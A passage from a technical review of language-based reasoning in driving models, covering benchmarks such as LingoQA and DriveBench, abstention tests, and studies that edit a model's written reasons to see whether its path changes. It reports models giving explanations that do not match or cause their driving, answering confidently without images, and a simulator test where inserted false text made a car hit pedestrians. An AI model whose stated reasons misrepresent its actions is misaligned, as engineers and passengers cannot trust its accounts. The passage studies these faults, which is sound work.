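| Long written reasoning | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Compact codes without paired reasons and actions | 1.37 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| XCoT codes | 1.32 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

Long written reasoning halved the final sideways error in lane changes, which was most of XCoT's improvement, but it slightly increased the sideways error in general driving. The short codes did better everywhere. XPeng estimates that generating 80 tokens of prose takes about 280 to 310 milliseconds, while generating six codes takes 40 to 65. The planner has about 83 milliseconds for each update. The error results suggest that information about the intended manoeuvre helps the planner, and that full sentences add little to it.

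The size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate experiment on lane changes, adding the codes alone cut the final sideways error by 25%, from 1.62 to 1.21 metres, and barely changed the error along the road. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing this experiment with the main results because it used a different selection of clips. Yet the figures for the model without reasoning are identical in both, to four decimal places. If the clips were the same, it is hard to see why the codes cut the error by 60% in one experiment and 25% in the other. All the tests were also open loop and used XPeng's own data.

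Learning to give reasons can make the driving worse. When XPeng trained the codes and the control of the car in the same layers of the network, the average error along the road in the first two seconds rose from 0.28 to 1.17 metres. Giving each task its own layers fixed this, but the error along the road over the full six seconds remained slightly higher than without reasoning.

#### When the reasoning makes no difference

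Song and colleagues found no benefit. They trained several versions of the same VLM on DriveMind, withholding different kinds of information from each, and tested them on 2,800 scenarios from nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on real driving. In the table, "motion and route" means a written summary of the car's current state, recent path and navigation goal. The scores are for a three-second plan, and higher is better.

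| What the model learned from | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images, motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Removing the written reasoning barely changed the scores, though the version with reasoning had slightly fewer collisions. Removing the images as well also made little difference. The scores fell sharply only when the summary of the car's motion and route was removed. A second VLM, LLaVA, showed the same pattern, and reinforcement learning did not help the version with reasoning.

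Song and colleagues' explanation, which they called the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, is that the model plans mainly by continuing the car's recent motion, and that its reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a step in planning.

They supported it with tests on models they had already trained. In one, they replaced the decision in the model's written reasoning with an incompatible decision from another scene, and the scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.2. In another, they mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but in every sample they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the original direction. The current version of the paper includes the replaced-decision test, although Manalu and colleagues describe the work as never intervening on the reasoning of a fixed model. For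 that test, the paper reports only the overall driving score, not how far each trajectory moved.

Song and colleagues also measured attention, which is roughly how heavily the model weights each part of its input. In the last layer, 27% of the planned path's attention went to the motion and route, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. They take this as further evidence of a disconnect, but 19% isn't negligible, and attention is only indirect evidence of what caused an output.

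The study's main weakness is that its closed-loop test hardly requires a driver to look at the road. A model without any camera images scored 92.5. The test covers only three seconds, and the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. A test that cannot detect the loss of the cameras probably cannot detect the benefit of reasoning about what they show. The most useful comparison would have been between models with and without reasoning when neither had the motion summary, but the main results include only the version with reasoning.

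The hypothesis is therefore well supported for these models on this benchmark. It doesn't contradict NVIDIA's results, which came from difficult cases where continuing as before is more likely to be a mistake.

A model does not seem to need written reasoning to drive well. NVIDIA's researchers report that SimLingo, a system by Renz and colleagues, had state-of-the-art results on the closed-loop test Bench2Drive, and they class it among models that mostly react without explicit reasoning. This result doesn't show what SimLingo's language training contributed, because that would require comparing versions trained with and without language.

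#### Reasoning without words

If the benefit comes from having an intermediate step, the step doesn't have to be in language. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) presents LCDrive, a model that reasons in internal codes. It drafts one second of driving, predicts where nearby road users would then be, and drafts the next second, up to five seconds ahead. It goes through this whole sequence twice before producing the final path.

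Hindsight is much less of a problem here because the codes are predictions about where other road users will be, and the recording shows where they went, whereas there is no such record of a driver's reasons. The method still has a gap, because the recorded road users were responding to the human driver, not to the manoeuvre the model drafted.

With the same training clips, reasoning in codes reduced the ADE from 1.76 metres to 1.67, and the share of clips with a collision in the first five seconds from 2.2% to 1.6%. Reinforcement learning reduced these further, to 1.63 metres and 0.8%. In a related experiment that gave the models the true positions of other road users, reinforcement learning improved the version that reasoned in codes but not the version that produced a path directly.

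Tan and colleagues also compared LCDrive with a model that reasoned in text, which had an ADE of 1.65 metres and collisions in 0.9% of clips. The comparison can't establish their conclusion that codes are better than words, because the text model was trained on more than 100 times as much driving data, while LCDrive had the extra round of reinforcement learning. They also claim that LCDrive had a lower error in every type of scenario, but their own breakdown shows a lower error for the text model in nine of the fifteen types. The text model's error was much lower for vehicles cutting in (1.88 metres against 2.39) and for lane changes (2.17 against 2.42). LCDrive was better in general driving, which made up 30% of the clips and so weighed heavily in the average.

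Codes like these would be a poor choice for anyone who wants to question the car. Tan and colleagues concede that their model can't easily turn its codes back into something a person can understand. XPeng's codes are a compromise. Each has a readable name, but a name like "yield to hazard" doesn't identify the hazard.

### Uses that need no talking car

Language can help engineers find weak spots during development, even if it never improves the planner directly. They can ask a model the same questions about thousands of recorded clips and compare its answers with sensor data or human labels. If the model keeps missing cyclists at dusk, they know what footage to collect. However, this tests the model that answers, so the results apply to the planner only if the two share the relevant parts, or if the planner makes the same mistake when engineers test it separately.

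NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super as a critic for a smaller model that drives the car. An engineer can then review the clips on which the two disagree. Unfaithful explanations are a fairly small problem here, because an explanation only has to lead the engineer to a clip worth watching. NVIDIA also suggests using the reasoning traces to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. Faithfulness matters more for this use, because a trace that played no part in the decision could point to the wrong component.

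Labels also help engineers decide what to train on. Most driving is uneventful, so if a model were trained on all of it, few of the examples would show a pedestrian stepping out. Wayve's team sorted its labelled events by action and behaviour and took at most 500 from each category, so that common events could not crowd out rare ones. Labels can be used this way even if they don't give the driver's true reason, as long as they group similar clips together.

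Engineers can also train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The large model may be too slow or too expensive to run in a car. One optional navigation feature of Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, needs two graphics processors with at least 70 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA proposes using Alpamayo 2 Super as an offline teacher for smaller models, and the licence lets companies deploy those models commercially. NVIDIA has not published how much distillation improves them.

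Other groups have tried similar methods. *Alpamayo-R1* lists systems such as VLM-AD, which uses a VLM as a supervisor only during training, and DiMA, which transfers a VLM's knowledge to a planner that contains no language model. A car with such a planner may drive better because of language, but it can't answer questions about its driving unless an engineer adds a separate commentator.

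## Are the answers true of the road scene?

A person with the footage can often check a single answer in seconds. But comparing several models requires checking hundreds of answers from each, and Marcu and colleagues found that rating them by hand took days. Researchers therefore usually use software to mark the answers, so the accuracy they report is reliable only if the software marks correctly.

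### How software marks an answer

Older measures, such as BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, count the words and short phrases that a model's answer shares with a human's reference answer, so scores depend more on phrasing than on meaning. In one example from Marcu and colleagues, the reference was "The traffic lights are showing green" and the model answered "The traffic lights are showing red". This wrong answer had a CIDEr score of 329. In another example, about how many cars were driving in the same direction, the reference was "None", and the correct answer "There are no cars driving in my direction" scored 0.11.

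A large language model can compare meanings, but it may grade too generously. GPT-4 gave credit to an answer that got the colour of a traffic light wrong, because the answer correctly mentioned a light. The prompt may have contributed, since it included instructions to be a compassionate grader and to reward partly correct answers.

Wayve's researchers trained a small classifier, Lingo-Judge, to do the job instead. Its input is a question, a human's answer and the model's answer, and its output is the probability that the model's answer is correct. The LingoQA test has 500 questions, each with two answers that Wayve's labellers wrote themselves. The score for a model's answer $\hat{y}$ is

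$$S = \max_{j \in \{0,1\}} F(\hat{y}, y_j)$$

where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two human answers and $F$ is the classifier's probability. Keeping the higher score means that the model has to match only one of them. This is sensible, because two people asked about the main hazard may name different ones and both be right.

Lingo-Judge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 95% of the answers in a held-out test. The researchers also used it to rank 15 models and two groups of people, and the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.95 (a value of 1 would mean an identical order). For both results, the classifier had been trained on other answers to the same 500 questions, and Marcu and colleagues warn that it probably won't work as well on new questions.

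Lingo-Judge is also less accurate on unfamiliar styles of answer. Its accuracy was about 82% on GPT-4V's answers but only 65% on those from FUYU, a model that tended to give long, mostly incorrect replies. Lingo-Judge gave FUYU a score of 45.4%, while human raters gave it 17.7%.

The Lingo-Judge classifier doesn't take the video as input, so it can't check a claim that the human answers don't cover. One question asked what was capturing the driver's attention. The human answer mentioned a lane change and a traffic light, while the model's answer mentioned keeping a safe distance from a bus lane on the left. Lingo-Judge accepted the model's answer with a probability of 0.57, but the human raters did not accept it.

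A more fluent mistake concerned a zebra crossing. When asked "Is any vehicle stopped at the zebra crossing?", the model answered "No, there are no vehicles stopped at the zebra crossing." The human answer was "There is no zebra crossing." The model's answer is literally true, but an engineer who read it would think that there was a crossing and that the model had checked it for vehicles. The human raters marked the answer wrong. Lingo-Judge gave it a probability of 0.93 and so counted it as correct. Because the formula keeps the higher score, a second human answer could not have changed this. Marcu and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the missing video, but here the human answer already contained the fact that the classifier needed.

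Convincing but false statements of this sort are usually called hallucinations. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that some are easy to detect, but others seem correct until someone examines them carefully.

### The scores so far

Two early figures of about 60% are easy to confuse. In September 2023, Kendall gave one for LINGO-1. He told Prakash that it had doubled in a month but did not say how Wayve had measured it. A few months later, Marcu and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 59.6% on LingoQA, against 96.6% for people.

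Kendall's figure compares LINGO-1 with human performance on an unknown test. The GPT-4V figure is the share of its answers that Lingo-Judge classified as correct, which is about 62% of the human score. The two figures are similar by coincidence, and both are now out of date.

The table combines the results from 2023 with those NVIDIA published in August 2026 for Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA gave the rival models' scores as margins behind its own, so their scores in the table were calculated by subtraction.

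| Who or what answered | LingoQA score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| People, five frames | 96.6 | 2023 |
| People, one frame | 81.8 | 2023 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 79.2 | 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 72.2 | 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1 | 2026 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 62.2 | 2026 |
| Wayve's LingoQA model, five frames | 60.8 | 2023 |
| GPT-4V, five frames | 59.6 | 2023 |
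| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 2026 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained on LingoQA but given no images | 38.8 | 2023 |

The last row shows how well a model can score without seeing the road. If 38.8 is the starting point and 96.6 the goal, GPT-4V covered 36% of the distance, and Alpamayo 2 Super covered 70% three years later.

NVIDIA's result calls for some caution because the company compared its own model, which it had developed for driving, mostly with general-purpose ones. Training on this kind of question helps a lot, as fine-tuning on LingoQA's training data raised the score of Wayve's model from 33.6 to 60.8. The human score also varies, since a second group of labellers scored 91.2. As models approach the human level, Lingo-Judge's mistakes could account for more of the remaining difference between them.

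Wayve's model also seems to have made little use of movement. With five frames instead of one, people scored about 15 points higher, because the extra frames helped them tell parked cars from traffic and notice lights changing. The model scored 57.0 with one frame and gained fewer than four points with five.

Some of the reference answers may also be flawed. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which describes a driving VLM and tests it on LingoQA, says that many reference answers in driving benchmarks cannot be inferred from the images alone, so a model that gets one of them right has guessed.

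Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an outside evaluation that includes the earlier Alpamayo-1.5, uses exact matching for its two multiple-choice data sets and a GPT-4 judge for one with open answers. But a model can guess the right answer more easily when the questions are multiple choice, particularly if the same option is usually right.

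### Answers without a view of the road

Researchers can test whether a model is guessing by taking the images away. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench. They put 20,498 questions to 12 VLMs under 17 conditions. One condition had clean images, 15 had images damaged by problems such as fog, darkness, water on the lens or a failed camera, and one had no images.

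When given no images, the VLMs still produced plausible answers about the road, and their scores were comparable to their scores with clean images.

This was possible partly because of the questions. DriveBench draws on an existing data set, DriveLM, in which the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement was "going straight", so a model could score over 70% by always choosing that option. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, removed questions that depended heavily on movement between frames, and favoured those that GPT-4o could interpret from a single image. The images should therefore have contained enough information to answer the remaining questions, although this selection probably also inflates GPT-4o's results.

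The scoring was also a problem, because invented answers got good marks on both word-overlap measures and GPT-based scores. A good score on tests like these is therefore weak evidence that VLMs use the images, though the results don't show that they never use them.

Xie and colleagues also found that the models could recognise damaged images to some extent, but explicitly mentioned the damage only when asked. An engineer can add that question to every test, but a passenger would have no reason to think of it.

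Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) later found similar problems with simpler questions. For *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, they wrote 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images, such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" They tested six open VLMs without fine-tuning them for the task, and the models also gave confident driving decisions when the image was blank.

Yes-or-no questions can show whether a model is biased toward one answer, if accuracy is measured separately for each. On the questions about bad weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both had an overall accuracy of 66.7%. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes (67.8%) or no (65.8%), but SmolVLM was right 85.8% of the time when the answer was no and only 43.8% when it was yes. A model with the same bias would miss more than half of all hazards when asked whether one is present, and its overall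 accuracy would not show this.

All six models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so these figures don't directly apply to a 34-billion-parameter driving model like Alpamayo 2 Super. The same tests would be worth running on it.

### Knowing when there isn't enough to go on

Partial input is more common than complete camera failure, which is rare. The model may see part of the scene clearly but lack something it needs, such as a second camera angle or enough frames to show whether a car is moving.

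Driving VLAs have especially little access to earlier frames. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* gives the example of a model that takes ten images a second from each of four cameras, at 200 tokens per image. A history of 0.4 seconds needs 3,200 tokens. Four seconds would need 32,000, and attention would take 100 times as much computation. If someone asks such a model which car reached the junction first, it may never have received the frames that contain the answer. The paper's system, AD-Memo, writes short notes about important objects and feeds them back into its input, which extends its memory to about ten seconds. But it has to select what to record before it receives the question.

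A model that lacks the evidence should decline to answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests for this with DriveAnswer, a benchmark of 20,151 questions about scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Each question has a strong version, which includes all the images needed to answer it, and a weak version, which leaves some of them out. The images are not blurred, and the object in question is often still visible.

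Suppose the question is whether the car ahead is moving. The strong version might show it in several successive frames, and the weak version in only one. The true answer is the same in both, but only the first gives the model grounds for it. To pass, a model has to meet both conditions:

$$\hat{z}^{+} = z^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{z}^{-} = \text{abstain}$$

Here $z^{*}$ is the correct answer, $\hat{z}^{+}$ is the model's response to the strong version and $\hat{z}^{-}$ is its response to the weak one. In the strictest test, the model must also draw boxes around all the relevant objects. A box counts if the area it shares with the reference box is at least half of the total area the two cover. The table gives percentages for five general VLMs on 2,830 test questions, before any training on the task.

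| Model | Correct with the evidence | Declined without it | Both | Both, with the evidence located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3 | 69.5 | 44.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4 | 44.1 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6 | 41.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5 | 29.3 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The best model, Gemma, got two thirds of the questions right but passed both halves of the test less than half the time. When it also had to locate the evidence, it succeeded about one time in five. The zeros in the last column may be partly an artefact, because those three models may write coordinates in a different format from the one the test requires. They were often right about whether an object was present but almost never drew an acceptable box.

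Questions about movement produced the starkest result. Qwen3-VL answered 83% of them correctly when it had the evidence, but passed both halves on only 1%. When it got a movement question right, it almost always answered the weak version too. Without the second test, the 83% would look like skill at judging movement.

Training can change this behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on about 13,200 pairs, with "abstain" as the correct response to each weak version. Gemma then responded correctly to both versions of 81% of the questions, up from 44%, and Qwen3-VL did so for 83%, up from 17%. Qwen3-VL answered under 2% of the weak versions, down from 51%. After further training on locating the evidence, each model passed the strictest test about 63% of the time.

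So the habit of always answering seems to come largely from training that seldom rewards a model for declining. It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to a real car. The training and test questions came from the same data set, nuScenes, and left out evidence in the same ways, so the models may partly have learned to recognise what a question with missing evidence looks like. Nguyen and colleagues checked their data for shortcuts, but they acknowledge that relying on nuScenes is a limitation and plan to add other sources.

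### What follow-up questions can show

According to Davies, Kendall tested one of LINGO-1's answers with a follow-up question on a street in north London. When asked about hazards, the model mentioned a row of parked cars. Kendall asked why it was concerned about them, and it replied that a pedestrian might step out from between them. He was pleased that the model could reason about risks that had not been immediately obvious to him.

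The first answer can be checked against the video. The second is good advice about parked cars in general, and a model could have produced it without looking at the street, because by then the parked cars were part of the conversation. Wayve's LingoQA model, for example, receives the earlier exchange along with the frames. In symbols, the second answer comes from

$$c_2 \sim p(c_2 \mid x, q_1, c_1, q_2)$$

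where $x$ is the footage, $q_1$ and $c_1$ are the first question and answer, and $q_2$ is the follow-up. If $c_1$ is false, the model can go on to explain, quite sensibly, why cars that don't exist are dangerous.

An answer isn't much more likely to be true because a model repeats it. In the *Financial Times* trial, LINGO-1 could explain its choice of speed but, by a second-hand account, kept answering that it could park at the bus stop despite repeated questioning. Asking three people independently whether a space is free helps because the third may notice what the others missed. Repeated answers from one model come from the same weights and, if the car hasn't moved, much the same images, so whatever caused the first mistake will probably cause the next one.

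In some tests, repeated answers are guaranteed to agree. Gangisetty and colleagues ran their models with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next token, so the same input should produce the same answer every time. Repeating a question is more informative if the software picks tokens partly at random. Varied answers then suggest that the model has no firm basis for any of them. If the answers agree, that shows only that the model strongly favours one answer, which may be wrong.

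Breaking the claim into parts is more useful because different faults need different repairs. LINGO-1 may have failed to detect the bus stop, which an engineer can test by asking "What is on the left side of the road?" Or it may have detected the stop without applying the rule that cars shouldn't park there, which the engineer can test by asking "May a car park at a bus stop?"

#### The wording of the question

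Gangisetty and colleagues also wrote two paraphrases and one negated version of each question. The models answered the paraphrases very consistently but did little better than chance on the negated questions. An engineer who checks an answer by rephrasing the question will therefore usually get the same answer again, whether or not it is true. Asking the opposite question is a harder test, and it can reveal an error without anyone checking the footage. If a model answers yes to both "Is it safe to park here?" and "Is it unsafe to park here?", one of the answers must be wrong.

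Leading questions are a particular problem with models that tend to say yes. On the bad-weather questions, Moondream, the smallest of the six models, answered yes in 76% of cases where yes was correct, but also in 53.5% of cases where it wasn't. If the two cases are equally common, the chance that a yes from Moondream is right is

$$\frac{0.760}{0.760 + 0.535} \approx 0.59$$

which is not much better than tossing a coin. The same calculation for LLaVA-OneVision, the most accurate of the six, gives 0.80. So the value of a yes depends heavily on which model gives it, and an engineer should measure this before relying on one.

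A question can also lead the model by what it assumes. The question about vehicles stopped at the zebra crossing assumed that there was a crossing, and so did the model's answer. "Did you slow down for the pedestrian?" would be worse, because it supplies both a pedestrian and a reason for slowing down. It is safer to start with "What is ahead of the car?" and ask about a pedestrian only if the answer mentions one.

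Engineers who have the recording can also change the images while keeping the question the same. If the answer to "What colour is the light?" is still "red" when the frames are blank, the model didn't get it from the traffic light. If the answer changes correctly whenever the light in the picture changes, the model is probably using the image. This test doesn't show what the planner based its decision on.

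## Do the stated reasons cause the driving?

If a driving VLA generates "slow down for the pedestrian" and the car slows, the text may have caused the slowing, or the text and the path may both have come from the same image of the pedestrian. Collecting more examples where the text and the path agree can't show which happened, because they would agree in either case.

Researchers can test whether the stated reasons affect the driving with an intervention, which changes one input and measures what else changes. They replace the text of the reasons, keep the camera images, the car's recent motion and the random seed the same, and have the model compute the path again. If the path changes, the new text must have caused it, because nothing else was different.

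If the path moves when someone deletes the text, the model needs some text there, but perhaps any words would do. A path that moves when someone changes the text's meaning is better evidence that the model acts on what the text states, especially if it moves the way the new meaning implies.

### Editing the reasons of four models

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, published tests of this kind on AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They made five edits to the text that each model had generated:

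- Delete: they removed the text.
- Filler: they replaced it with dots of the same length in tokens.
- Swap: they inserted a decision from another scene, such as accelerating to keep up with the vehicle ahead where the model had slowed for speed bumps.
- Negate: they reversed the decision with a fixed template.
- Rewrite: they had a language model, Llama, write a different decision, so that "nudge left" because of a truck on the right became "nudge right" because of a truck on the left.

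They measured the effect with ADE and FDE. These usually compare a planned path with a human driver's, but here they compare two paths from the same model, so a large value means that the edit changed the path a lot and not that the model drove badly. For a scene $s$ and an edit $T$, the change is

$$d_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows from the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path that follows from the edited text, and $D$ is ADE or FDE.

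A network may react to any new wording, even if the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also had Llama paraphrase each text, and subtracted the effect of this harmless change:

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

If a new decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, $\Delta_T$ is 0.6 metres. A value near zero means that the new decision had no more effect than the paraphrase.

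For comparison, they also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives the average ADE in metres. DriveLM has 799 test scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA data set in the format the Alpamayo models use, has 349.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Negate | Rewrite | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
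| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

The largest effect of a changed decision was in Alpamayo-1.5, where rewriting it moved the path by 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the rewritten decision had

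$$\frac{0.639}{3.28} \approx 0.19$$

or about 19% of the effect of losing the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude from results like this that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

Whether the stated decision affects the driving only "weakly" depends on the comparison. Blanking the cameras removes everything the model knows about the road ahead, and changing one sentence is unlikely to matter as much. In absolute terms, the rewritten decision moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. However, ADE and FDE measure distance but not direction, so they show that the path moved, but not that it moved towards the new decision.

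Whether AutoVLA and ORION had any text affected their driving more than the text's content did. On PhysicalAI-AV, deleting AutoVLA's text had six times the effect of swapping in another scene's decision. Rewriting the decision had some effect on AutoVLA, but on ORION it had no more effect than a paraphrase.

The results for Alpamayo-R1 are harder to interpret because having Llama rewrite its decision had a clear effect, but negating the decision or swapping in one from another scene had little. Llama's rewrites may have stayed closer to the scene and to the model's usual style, whereas a swapped-in decision could mention a vehicle that wasn't there.

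All three changes to the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's text altered its planned path, but deleting the text had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. Contradictory text can therefore change the path, even though the model plans much the same path without any text. In ordinary driving, the images and the car's motion seem to supply most of the information that the text would add.

### Taking the named object out of the picture

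Editing the text can't show whether the text names the real cause of a decision. For that, someone has to change the scene. Manalu and colleagues found the object that each model had named as its reason, erased it from the camera frames, and ran the model again to get a new text and a new path. They used an image editor called ObjectClear, which also removes shadows and reflections. The change in the path is

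$$d_{-o}(s) = D\big(a^{-o}(s),\, a(s)\big)$$

where $a$ is the original path and $a^{-o}$ is the path after the removal of object $o$. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

None of the new texts treated the missing object as if it were still there. This suggests that these models name an object only when they have detected it, which is encouraging after the VLMs that described roads they had not been shown. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues inspected every case but give only examples of these mismatches and do not report how often they occurred.

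The most useful measure of faithfulness would be how far the path moves when an engineer removes the named object, compared with when they remove another object of similar size. If the car still slows at the zebra crossing without the pedestrian, the pedestrian was probably not the reason. The exception is when either the pedestrian or a braking vehicle ahead would have been enough to make the planner slow. Removing only one of them then changes nothing, so the engineer has to remove each separately and then both together.

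If the path changes, the pedestrian may have affected it through the text or directly through the images. The engineer can tell these apart by erasing the pedestrian from the images but keeping the original text, then restoring the pedestrian and inserting the text the model generated when the pedestrian was erased.

### Going left when the text says right

Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited texts with the paths that came with them. They selected scenes in which the text said the car would go left or right, and checked which side of its starting line the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), no better than chance.

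This is the study's most striking result, but the end point of a path is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre. The Alpamayo models plan 6.4 seconds ahead, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 89 metres in that time. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that simply stays in its lane for a distance $L$ ends up to one side by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{L^2}{2R}$$

With $L$ at 89 metres and a gentle bend of radius 1,000 metres, $y$ is about 4 metres. A 1.9-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre-wide lane can nudge at most 0.8 metres to either side of the centre. If the road bends left and the car nudges right as its text states, the path still ends well to the left and counts as a contradiction. Manalu and colleagues do not describe any correction for the shape of the road.

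In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) also point out that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. They judged 150 texts from Alpamayo-1.5 by hand and set aside 50 as unreliable, mostly because the images did not support a claim in the text about the scene. Of the other 100, 74 came with a path that carried out the stated manoeuvre. The sample included braking and lane keeping, so 74% isn't a corrected figure for left and right, but it would be hard to explain if the texts carried no information about the paths.

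Some of the directional finding still holds. Bends to the left and right should roughly cancel over many scenes, so if the models usually nudged as stated, the "left" paths should on average end further left than the "right" ones. The median end points of the two groups differed by 0.01 metres for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1. This is only weak evidence against the models, because if the end points were scattered by about 5 metres, a real difference of a metre could vanish by chance in a sample of this size. The end point of Alpamayo-1.5's path therefore can't confirm the stated direction, but this doesn't show that the model contradicted itself in 84 scenes. The human check suggests that about a quarter of its otherwise sound texts don't match their paths.

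The comparison with AutoVLA is also uneven. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended 7 metres apart on DriveLM, which suggests turns rather than nudges. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a text about turning left and a left-turning path. This would explain how a model's path can nearly always match its text but barely change when the decision is swapped.

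The problem with bends doesn't affect the editing tests, because those tests compare two paths on the same road. An engineer could fix the directional test the same way, by changing "left" to "right" in the text and measuring how far the path shifts and to which side.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Three other studies reach different conclusions about the Alpamayo models. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found a strong influence. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) found that Alpamayo-R1's path deviates much more when its stated reason changes. The studies differ in what they changed and where.

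| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | Scenes | What happened to the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | Alpamayo-1.5 | The written decision | 349 real driving events | Moved 0.48 to 0.64 m more than after a paraphrase |
| Nguyen, Guo and colleagues | Alpamayo-1.5 | The whole text | Two empty roads in a simulator | Became 0.33 to 0.39 m shorter over two seconds after a text about stopping |
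| Chembu and colleagues | Alpamayo-1.5 | The whole text, with some inputs masked | One real scene | Did not change |
| Priyadershi and Frtunikj | Alpamayo-R1 | The camera images | 1,996 real driving clips | Deviated 5.3 times as much if the text also changed |

#### Strong or weak influence

The Uber team inserted sentences such as "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" while the simulated road was empty. Alpamayo-1.5 shortened its path, and lengthened it when the inserted text was an instruction to accelerate. The path therefore changed to match the meaning of the text, which the KAIST distances could not show.

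For a single planning step, the two studies found changes of similar size. The results look different because Manalu and colleagues compared the changes with the effect of blank cameras, while Nguyen, Guo and colleagues compared them with the ordinary variation in the model's paths. The Uber team also ran the test in closed loop, inserting the false text at every step, so the effects added up. After 5.9 seconds, a car that kept receiving the text about a stationary vehicle was 20 metres behind one that used its own text.

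In a harsher test, they put an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car always stopped without the inserted text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false text had no effect. The model seems to follow the text when the obstacle is small or off to the side, and the images when the obstacle fills the view. The researchers describe their effect sizes as upper bounds, because the model had learned from real footage and probably relied less on the simulator's unfamiliar images. The KAIST figures come from data in the model's own format, so they are likely to be closer to its behaviour on the road.

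Two of the inserted texts differ only in the reason for stopping, which is a pedestrian in one and a stationary car in the other. The paper doesn't discuss this comparison. The texts shortened the path by 0.35 and 0.39 metres on one road, and by 0.33 metres each on the other. The word "stop" seems to have had the effect, regardless of which obstacle followed it. This is not surprising, since both obstacles were supposed to be blocking the lane and called for the same response. These tests therefore show the influence of a stated decision much more clearly than the influence of a stated reason. To test the reason, researchers would need pairs of texts with the same decision but reasons that call for different driving, such as slowing for a speed bump and slowing for a child at the kerb.

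#### ORION reacts to words but not to their meaning

The KAIST and Uber studies agree about ORION. Fu and colleagues, who built it, showed example scenes in which its path followed its reasoning, and called its interpretability surprising. The Uber team also found close agreement between ORION's texts and its actions, ranging from 74% to 100% depending on the situation. When the car was approaching a stopped car, agreement was 92% for ORION and 13% for Alpamayo-1.5.

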